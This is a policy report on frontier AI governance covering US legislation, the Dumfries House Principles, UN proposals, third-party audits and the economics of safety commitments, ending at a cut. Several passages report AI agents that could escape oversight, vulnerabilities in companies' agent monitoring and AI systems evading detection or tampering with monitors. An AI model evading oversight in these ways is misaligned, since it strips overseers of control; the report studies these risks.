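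Microsoft has a commercial interest in its proposals. The heaviest testing would fall on the developers of the most advanced models, who are often its rivals. Microsoft also sells identity and security software, and it recommends that companies check their customers' identities and give every AI agent a distinct identity. Still, its paper makes it harder to argue that the industry as a whole wants to avoid regulation.

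### What the midterms change

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November and will take control of Congress in January. The majority party chairs the committees and decides which bills get hearings and votes, so Johnson and Cruz will lose much of their power to delay a bill.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to succeed Cruz as its chair. In October she published six principles for frontier AI. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) presents them as a basis for both legislation and executive action. They include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

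All unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce both versions of the FRONTIER Act, Warner's bill, the MONITOR Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Kennedy's off-switch bill, and the committees would have to start over. The SAFE AI Act would be less affected because it is still a discussion draft.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote, so Democrats need Republican support. Two possible partners are Hawley, who called for compulsory testing on the day of the accord, and Maloy. A few Republicans could help get a bill through the Senate, but Trump could veto it. Overriding him would take two thirds of both houses, which would require far more Republican votes.

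The easier route is a bill that Trump is willing to sign. He has already signed an accord acknowledging that it may make sense to write its steps into law, and his administration has long wanted to override state AI laws. He may therefore insist on preemption in return for his signature. Democrats will have more power in January to demand strong federal standards in exchange for preemption, but less reason to hurry, since the state laws remain in force while they negotiate.

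## Civil society forums and international talks

While Congress argued over a federal statute, others tried to widen the discussion beyond American politicians and developers. Delegates from 170 countries met in Geneva for a UN dialogue on governing AI, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Scotland, and 21 governments called for compulsory tests. None of these efforts has yet produced a text that binds developers.

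### The King's invitation

On 17 September 2026 King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, and asked them to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide the technology. According to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026), his guests included Jensen Huang, Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The meeting was planned for about 30 senior industry figures, and the reported guest list also included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI (Stan, 2026, *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*).

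The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting. It then spent about two months developing a text in confidential talks with the participants. On 4 December it published the ten Dumfries House Principles, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the people who had worked on them. He thanked them for listening to one another despite "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

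It is not entirely clear who agreed to the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from those five companies and Amazon only as contributors, and does not mention signatures. This matters for holding companies to the text, because a company that only contributed could say it never promised anything.

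The announcement also mentions "leading voices from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy" at the reception. It quotes the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering but names no campaign group. Outsiders could compare drafts of the EU code, but these talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what participants disagreed about or whether anyone changed the companies' minds.

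### Checking the ten principles

Each principle comes with a set of "practical implications", some of which Politico reported. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) summarises them and lists the ten headings, which appear here in shortened form:

| Principle | Does it contain a duty that outsiders could test? |
|---|---|
| AI is an essential engine of human progress | No. This is a belief about AI, and no company could breach it |
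| Prudence at the frontier is common sense | No. It would need a threshold of danger and a rule for what happens there |
| AI must serve people and the environment | No. It would need something like a limit on a data centre's emissions |
| Power should not be unaccountable | No. It would need to name who can hold a company to account |
| Humans stay accountable where stakes are ultimate | Partly. People should be able to appeal to a human against the most serious decisions |
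| The principles apply to the physical world too | No. It only extends the scope of the others |
| AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | No. It would need a test that a model could fail |
| Benefits and burdens should be shared fairly | No. Somebody would have to define a fair share |
| AI should expand fulfilling work | No. It would need a measure of such work |
| AI should widen the benefits of education | No. It would need a target, such as a number of pupils |

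The right of appeal comes closest to a testable duty. It covers decisions in areas such as health, justice, education and security, so a journalist could ask a hospital that uses AI to rank patients whether they can have a doctor review their ranking. But the hospital would have to provide the appeal, not the developer, so the most concrete duty in a principle the companies helped write falls mainly on their customers.

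Two other implications concern developers more directly. Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. Legislators could make this protection a legal duty by defining manipulation. Data centres that companies build without involving local people may prove unsustainable, but this warning does not commit anyone to consulting them.

Huang and Amodei disagree, but both can accept the wording that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Huang told the September meeting that a company should hold back an unsafe product and keep engineering, and that each company should judge this for itself. Amodei wants agreed limits on the pace of development, with outside checks. The managers of Larkfield, the invented developer, could also have accepted the wording on the day they raised their danger threshold from five networks to eight.

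The foundation states that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge the principles only as failed regulation. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads an international association for safe AI, also welcomed the principles, but he told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. His complaint is reasonable, because a company that ignored all ten principles would face no penalty and no one is responsible for checking whether companies follow them.

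### Three proposals in one day

On the Monday four days after the Dumfries House meeting, three separate groups made proposals as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, co-led the work on safe and secure AI for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they argue that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also call for developers to publish their safety protocols, and for clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after release.

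The co-leads accept that the UN works under constraints, so they suggest steps it could take immediately. It could give its scientific panel on AI a formal channel into the negotiations before the dialogue resumes next May. It could also assemble a common baseline for safety from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments and the technical standards that engineers already use. A few countries could test how well their different rules work together. These steps are modest, but a ready-made baseline might help governments with only a few officials working on AI.

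The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further and sought binding safety measures, warning that AI's development could outpace people's ability to control it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The countries came from Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia but did not include the United States or China, so The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questioned how far global rules could reach.

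The absence of the United States is a larger obstacle to rules about internal deployment than to rules about sales. The EU can already fine American developers over the models they sell there, and other governments could pass similar laws. But a model that stays on a company's computers in California never enters their markets.

The third proposal, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, came two days before Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council. It calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other, and for common ways to measure models and report incidents. The standards would also cover AI that improves itself. OpenAI wants the United States to lead. Curi (2026) noted in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the proposal followed talks between the United States and China.

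| Proposal | Main request | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UN co-leads' roadmap | Independent tests before release and a common UN baseline | Nobody; it is advice to the UN and governments |
| Statement by 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory tests and perhaps an international oversight body | No developer, until a government makes it law |
| OpenAI's standards | Shared measurements and incident reports, with US leadership | No developer, until governments or companies adopt them |

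### What counts as an incident

The proposals overlap most on incident reporting. At the Security Council on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman asked for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share new threats. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also describes Amodei's proposal to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems so that states could assess what frontier models can do.

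A common definition would be useful because the existing ones conflict. California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act. A researcher counting reported incidents in both places would get different totals for the same conduct.

A requirement to report losses of control would also be hard to write. The American state laws count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and developers may resist a much broader definition. Bengio was worried about systems that act against instructions and try to evade detection, which can happen many times in a laboratory without hurting anybody. A way to classify incidents, which Altman requested, might help, since governments could require a short notice for a minor escape and a full report for a serious one.

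### What civil society groups can do

Civil society groups have influenced frontier AI rules in at least six ways:

- **Convening.** The Ditchley Foundation brought rival companies together and ran the talks on the text.
- **Drafting.** METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks, and three groups sponsored SB 53 in California.
- **Commenting.** Charities and experts sent in responses to the drafts of the EU code.
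- **Scoring.** The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices.
- **Suing.** Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology took OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face breach.
- **Campaigning.** A coalition including Consumer Reports urged Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weak federal ones.

A convener has considerable power over who speaks but depends on the guests' goodwill. If the Ditchley Foundation had insisted on a numerical danger threshold, Nvidia or OpenAI could have stopped coming. A group can sue a company without its goodwill, but only if the company has broken a law or a promise.

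Civil society groups had their clearest influence on a text with the EU code. With help from members of the European Parliament, they got a duty to look for risks to fundamental rights restored. They were able to object to a published draft by citing a statute.

The White House did not publish its August review framework, so Americans for Responsible Innovation could criticize the secrecy but could not propose a better definition of a covered model. Campaigners may have had more influence at Dumfries House, where some civil society representatives attended, but those who did not attend did not see the text until it was final.

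The cost of attending also keeps people out. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a dedicated trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, to pay for governments, researchers and civil society groups that cannot afford to attend. A company can send a delegation to London, Geneva and New York in the same autumn, but without such a fund a small charity can attend one meeting at most.

Vague wording weakens several of these methods. Wang and colleagues could score companies on the 2023 White House pledges because the companies had promised things like outside testing, which can be checked against public evidence. Nobody could score a company on whether it believes in being careful. California's attorney general can sue OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about its testing, but he would struggle to prove that a statement of values was false.

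### Does a wider circle make the text vaguer?

The Dumfries House Principles suggest that involving more parties weakens commitments, since the companies and their guests agreed on little that anyone could enforce. The EU code suggests otherwise, since about a thousand people took part and the final text still sets firm deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The White House accord contains no numbers, even though only six companies signed it.

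The power to refuse probably matters more than the size of the group. In the EU, participants had no vote, and a company that disliked the code still had to obey the AI Act. At Dumfries House, the companies could have withheld their support and missed only a reception at Buckingham Palace. An organiser in that position has to find wording that even the most reluctant important guest will accept. Three texts are a small sample, but they suggest that legislators can invite many people to help write a rule if they have already decided that there will be one.

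### From principles to rules

Supporters of broad principles can fairly reply that these often come before precise rules. In November 2023 the United States, the EU and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general agreement on managing the riskiest AI, at a summit in England, as the BBC's *King Charles* reported. Less than seven months later, sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments, which still left the danger thresholds to be set afterward, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Many of those companies then published frameworks, and California eventually made such frameworks compulsory.

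Before the Bletchley summit, METR had introduced the idea of a safety framework and Anthropic had published one. The summit's declaration may have persuaded more governments and companies to take an interest, but the specifics came from specialists. Broad principles seem to help most when someone already has a workable rule to offer the people who have just agreed to them.

The order of events is also less favourable this time. At Seoul in 2024, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The later promise of "prudence at the frontier" is weaker, so it can hardly be a step towards the earlier one. The principles could have more effect on subjects that safety frameworks mostly leave out, such as appeals to a human, the protection of children and the effects of data centres on their neighbours.

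The King wants "more rapid and practical implementation", and the British government could pursue it through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to negotiate a global agreement on AI that leaders would ratify at their summit in Manchester, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Burnham has warned that waiting until the summit, in November 2027, would be too slow. Countries might realistically agree on a shared definition of an incident sooner, since Bengio and Altman have both asked for one and no country would have to slow its own developers to adopt it.

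## Outside audits of developers' promises

A common definition of an incident would make companies' reports easier to compare, but someone outside the company still has to check that they are true. The six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Companies that sign the EU code must have their riskiest models assessed by independent evaluators, if they can find qualified ones.

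In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed plan for outside audits. They define an audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep access to non-public information. The auditor finds out whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose Larkfield hires an auditor, who checks, among other things, its promise that an employee will watch every hacking test. The audit might go like this:

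1. Larkfield and the auditor agree on the standard, which here is Larkfield's own framework. The auditor turns each promise into a question with an answer, such as "Who watched each test?"
2. They agree on access. The auditor needs the test records and the right to interview staff.
3. The auditor gathers evidence. She picks twelve of the year's sixty tests at random and finds an observer's name on ten. The testers admit that nobody watched the other two.
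4. She drafts her finding, which is that Larkfield broke its promise in two of the twelve tests she sampled, and so perhaps in about ten of the sixty. Larkfield can correct factual errors before she signs it.
5. The board and senior managers read the full report. The public gets a summary or a redacted copy, and a regulator may get more.
6. Larkfield's managers have to fix the problem. The auditor cannot make them, so if they do nothing, it is up to the board, a regulator or customers to act.

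Larkfield might refuse to hand over the test records. When a developer refuses without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other industries do.

### Testing a model is a different job

Outsiders' work at AI companies has mostly been testing models. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For the next version, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

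A test like this would not reveal who can copy a model's weights or whether managers ignored a warning. Guidance on outside assessments from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, expressly excludes broader audits and checks of regulatory compliance.

A correct test result can also give the wrong impression of a company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. Outside auditors may examine a public chatbot while employees use a riskier internal version with wider permissions. The company may relax a filter the week after the test. Or it may put strong safeguards on its product but protect the model's weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors praised.

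### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. An audit can reach a high level even if it finds that the company's safeguards are very poor. The costs below are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they can establish | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
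| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, mostly from the outside, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between what staff write down and what they do |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems with safeguards removed, samples of logs, decision records, staff in many roles | Sloppiness, selective test results and broken promises in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
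| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including the hardware, with surprise inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

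At level 1, an auditor would largely have to take Larkfield's word that somebody watched its tests. At level 2, she could sample the records and find the two tests that nobody watched. She would probably need level 3 to notice if Larkfield's managers had forged the observers' names, and level 4 if they had also tampered with her monitoring tools.

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it projected that level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year and level 3 possibly by early 2027, given heavy investment. Level 4 is meant for very high-stakes uses, such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

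Level 2 is the lowest level that would do much to enforce a framework, because most promises concern what staff do. It is also affordable, since one million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company becomes a "large frontier developer" under the state laws. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could win this business, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are not neutral about how much auditing is needed. But their case for deeper access does not depend on who does the audits.

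### What outsiders have reviewed so far

METR has published more of these reviews than anyone else. METR's *Updates* lists them, and the table shows the main ones that went beyond testing a single model.

| Published | Subject | Access | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models | Unredacted drafts, written and spoken answers | Redactions justified on balance |
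| March 2026 | Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents | One METR employee for three weeks, on some of the systems | Several new vulnerabilities |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's February report on automated AI research | A report that Anthropic was still revising | A staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk |
| May 2026 | Internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Agents could plausibly escape oversight on a small scale, but not robustly |
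| October 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents | Two outsiders for three weeks | A number of new vulnerabilities |
| November 2026 | How far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Risk low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

Brundage and colleagues count the first of these, by METR (2025), among the earliest level 1 audits. The two three-week exercises are more like Larkfield's audit because each tested whether a safeguard worked, and each found weaknesses in it. None of the six checked every promise in a framework.

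The reviews have had some effect. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and framing of Anthropic's staff survey, and to the detail of its questions. METR expected Anthropic to change the report in response to the review process, and published one review of the old version and one of the anticipated revision. Readers could therefore see both METR's objections and the improved text.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which reviewed four companies, had the widest scope. It examined the potential for "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run on their own without any human knowing or permitting it. The companies had no right to approve the published report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and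 withdrew. METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes the report less useful to a customer choosing between Google and Meta.

### How much the public gets to see

The terms of outside reviews still vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They had started under older terms and expected future reviews to have different ones.

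Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had almost the opposite problem. The reviewers saw a great deal and could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

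Anthropic has a good reason for withholding evidence, since detailed instructions for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse. But much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders who would have interpreted it differently have no way to challenge the conclusions drawn from it.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep audit findings private. Cooley (2026) warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in the process. After California's case against OpenAI, companies will probably take that advice. But a report written to limit legal risk may leave out what the board most needs to know.

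### Who pays, and who is qualified

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that causes trouble. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. A common safeguard in financial auditing is to flag any client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. This would be very hard to apply to frontier AI, because even a firm that audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its income from each.

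Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money, so a developer can punish even a donor-funded auditor by not inviting it back. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and could survive without fees from developers. But it says its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this dependence influenced what it published.

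Qualified auditors are also scarce. Miles Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. AVERI, the nonprofit Brundage founded to promote such audits after leading policy research at OpenAI, planned to have 14, according to The Decoder. Many other experts hold shares in AI companies. Excluding them all would shrink the pool further, so Brundage and colleagues would apply the strictest rule to lead auditors, who could own no direct stake in the company they audit.

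Accounting and cybersecurity firms have far more staff and know how to check records, but most lack experience with frontier models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that audits need both kinds of expertise. The firm she runs sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Larkfield example supports it. An accountant could find the missing observers, but might not know whether twenty simulated networks are a fair test of hacking ability.

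Auditors can also be a security risk. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. An audit firm holding the secrets of six developers would be a much more attractive target.

Finally, auditors have no settled standard to apply. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several testing organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard, AEF-1. It covers the terms of the work, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and any limits on access or publication, but not how good a safeguard has to be. Brundage and colleagues found no accepted set of criteria detailed enough to judge that, and few criteria in existing law. Until somebody writes them, auditors will mostly measure companies against the companies' own frameworks, some of which are vague.

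### Four remedies

Accreditation would deal with unqualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's credentials. This would set a minimum standard, but a company could still pick the most lenient accredited auditor.

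Rotation would stop auditors from growing too comfortable with a developer. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's financial audit must step aside after five years. Replacing the whole audit firm would be difficult for AI at first, because a new firm would need months to learn a developer's systems and there may be no suitable replacement. Changing only the lead auditor would be more realistic.

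Under pooled payment, companies would pay into a common fund, and someone else would choose each company's auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a version of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that auditors under the old system regularly recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, some factories were randomly assigned auditors paid from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so these results can't be attributed to pooled payment alone. The inspectors could also check the auditors' figures by measuring pollution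 again, and AI audits often can't be checked this way.

Government examiners would not depend on the company's money or goodwill, and a statute could give them a legal right of access. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, mainly because most governments struggle to recruit and keep experts. But by their own figures, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo Research combined, which weakens this argument. The United States is further behind, and its examiners would be as exposed to political swings as any other federal regulator.

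Pooled payment looks like the best first step. It removes the company's choice of auditor without needing many more experts, and the six signatories could set it up without waiting for Congress. They would need somebody independent to assign the auditors, because if the developers' planned standards body did it, the companies would still be collectively choosing their auditors.

### The auditors of 2026 and 2028

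The first auditors under the accord are due by 31 December 2026, and Illinois's compulsory audits begin a year later. The terms in the right-hand column come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | Accord | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company's safety controls work | Whether the company followed its framework and the act's rules on publication and honesty |
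| Who may do it | Anyone independent; the accord has no definition | A competent third party with experience of using frontier safety experts; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Access | For the company and the auditor to negotiate | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
| Who gets the results | A committee of the company's board | The public and the state, with redactions |
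| When the auditor must finish | No date | No date, but the company must publish within 30 days of receiving the report |

Under the accord, readers may learn little more than each auditor's name. Desai points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. An auditor might even assess controls it had helped to design. To judge an audit, readers therefore need to know what the auditor examined, what it left out and whether the company could block an unfavourable report. An auditor that only tested one chatbot for three weeks, for example, would establish very little about the company.

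The Illinois reports should be much more informative. Each must describe any "material deviations" from the act's requirements, explain them and assess the company's internal controls. It must also state the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. If Larkfield left two tests unwatched and the auditor considered that material, the public could read about it.

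Some of the first audit reports may not arrive until well into 2029, because a developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028 but could hire its first as late as December 2028. Illinois's own requirement to follow a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an early auditor would have only a short record to examine.

The audit covers the act's section on frameworks, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor would check whether Larkfield followed its own procedure for handling the break-in at the water company, but would not have to decide whether Larkfield should have reported the break-in to the state.

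Developers can require auditors to read sensitive documents on company premises without taking notes. They can also redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify what they remove. Illinois receives the redacted version too, and the act gives it no express right to the full one. If a company redacted a serious weakness for security reasons, state officials might have to open an investigation to find out what it was.

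## Competitive pressure and competition law

A company may profit from breaking a promise even if an audit establishes that it did so. How much it profits depends largely on what its rivals do. A developer that delays a release until its safeguards are ready loses little if everybody else waits too, but may lose a lot if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing to wait together, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States.

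### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose a developer is tempted to break a rule that its main rival obeys. Breaking it would bring a gain from getting ahead, *b*, and save the cost of complying, *c*. But there is a chance, *q*, that somebody punishes the breach with a penalty, *F*. Breaking the rule also adds to the chance of an accident by an amount, *p*, and the developer would bear a share of the accident's cost, *L*. On these terms, keeping the rule pays if

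*qF* + *pL* ≥ *b* + *c*

Take an invented developer called Stonebridge, with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, ten times Larkfield's. Its rule is to hold back each model until the safeguards are ready. All the figures here are invented and in millions of dollars. Releasing early would earn Stonebridge 200 and save it 30, so breaking the rule is worth 230. It would also add 2% to the chance of an accident that would cost Stonebridge 1,000, an expected loss of 20. The rest depends on the penalty:

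| What Stonebridge risks by breaking the rule | Expected penalty | Expected accident cost | Total, against a gain of 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a pledge, a 50% chance of losing 60 in reputation | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A certain fine of 1 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| A certain fine of 1 a day for 90 days | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| A 50% chance of a fine of 3% of turnover, or 600 | 300 | 20 | 320 |

The three fines resemble California's maximum for one violation, the daily maximum in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and the EU's maximum. Only the fine resembling the EU's maximum would make Stonebridge keep the rule. The pledge has no legal force, but it deters Stonebridge more than a fine of 1 that is sure to be imposed.

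The expected size of the penalty therefore matters more than whether a statute or a pledge imposes it. Larkfield's turnover is only 2,000, so a 3% fine under the statute would be 60. With the same stakes and the same 50% chance of punishment, its total expected penalty would be 50, the same as Stonebridge's under the pledge.

Legal form still matters indirectly. A regulator that can demand documents is more likely than a newspaper to discover a breach, and it can also fine the company 600. But a high maximum fine is not enough by itself. Stonebridge would have to expect at least a 35% chance of paying the full 600. If the regulator usually charged a third of the maximum, the total would be only 220 even if punishment were certain.

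Legislators could also raise the developer's share of the accident's cost. Suppose the accident would cost 10,000 in total, of which other people would bear 9,000. If courts made Stonebridge pay for all of it, its expected accident cost would rise from 20 to 200, and the pledge would be just enough to make compliance worthwhile. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants any new law to leave companies' existing liability for harm intact. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but doubts that it is enough on its own. One reason for doubt is that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is least effective at deterring the most damaging accidents.

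The formula leaves out several factors that could favour compliance. Managers may care about safety for its own sake. Recruits and customers may reward a careful company, as Amodei argues, and so may investors. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day it announced new limits on its own development. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not panic. Regulators may also be able to take a model off the market, which could cost a company more than any fine.

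The formula also assumes that the developer knows the chance of an accident. Nobody does, and managers who want to release a model have a reason to guess low. If Stonebridge's managers convinced themselves that the added risk was 0.5%, the expected cost of an accident would fall from 20 to 5.

### When the rival may cheat

The example so far assumes that Stonebridge's rival, Fernhill, keeps the rule. If Stonebridge instead expects Fernhill to release early, releasing early too would no longer put it ahead, but would keep it from falling behind. Suppose falling behind would cost it 300, because customers who switch to Fernhill rarely come back. Breaking the rule is then worth 330, including the saving of 30. The large fine, which was enough when Fernhill kept the rule, gives a total of 320 and now falls slightly short.

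Under that fine, both companies keep the rule if each trusts the other, and both break it if neither does. With these figures, Stonebridge should comply unless it thinks Fernhill is more than 90% likely to cheat. Under the pledge, Stonebridge should break the rule whatever Fernhill does, and Fernhill can reach the same conclusion if its stakes are similar. A pledge may also lose force as breaches spread, since one of five offenders attracts less criticism than a lone offender.

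Outside checks can change how developers behave even if they don't increase the fine. If outside evaluators at Fernhill can confirm that the company is waiting, Stonebridge has less reason to rush. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading developer as saying it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic's recent choices give a rough idea of how much a company will do alone. It has committed to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh, citing Reuters, writes that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law that would bind everyone. The 14 days are a real concession, but one would expect this gap from a company whose rivals have made no such promise.

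### What the game theory finds

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies whether voluntary promises can work in such a race. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy strategies that have done well for others.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), from the same line of research, sets out the payoffs. Two teams race over many rounds. In each round they share a fixed benefit from the market in proportion to their speed. A safe team pays for its precautions, while an unsafe team saves the money and moves faster. For example, if the benefit is 100, safety costs 10 and an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast, a team earns these amounts per round:

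| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 40 | 30 |
| Team is unsafe | 60 | 50 |

Being unsafe raises the payoff by 20, whatever the rival does. In Stonebridge's case, by contrast, the temptation to cheat was stronger when a rival cheated. Over the whole race, the model also includes the prize for winning and the risk that unsafe work ends in disaster.

Han and colleagues found that punishing every team that takes risks can make society worse off, because in some races the danger is low enough for the benefits of speed to outweigh it. They also modelled races in which teams could choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, and peers or an institution punished only those that broke it. This led to good outcomes for society in every short-race scenario they considered.

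The result is encouraging for a body like the planned Standards Authority, which could write fines into its membership contract. It offers much less support for the White House accord. Teams in the model choose whether to make a commitment but are bound by it once they do, whereas the accord has no penalty for a signatory that breaks its word. Han and colleagues assume that *qF* in the earlier formula is large enough to matter, and the accord's critics doubt that it is.

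The model also simplifies safety. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later summary of this research, notes that the teams could only be safe or unsafe. Real developers are usually somewhere in between and can argue about whether eight broken networks should count as safe. An agreement is much harder to enforce when the parties can dispute what counts as a breach. The findings are also mathematical results about imagined teams, not observations of companies.

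### Developers outside the agreement

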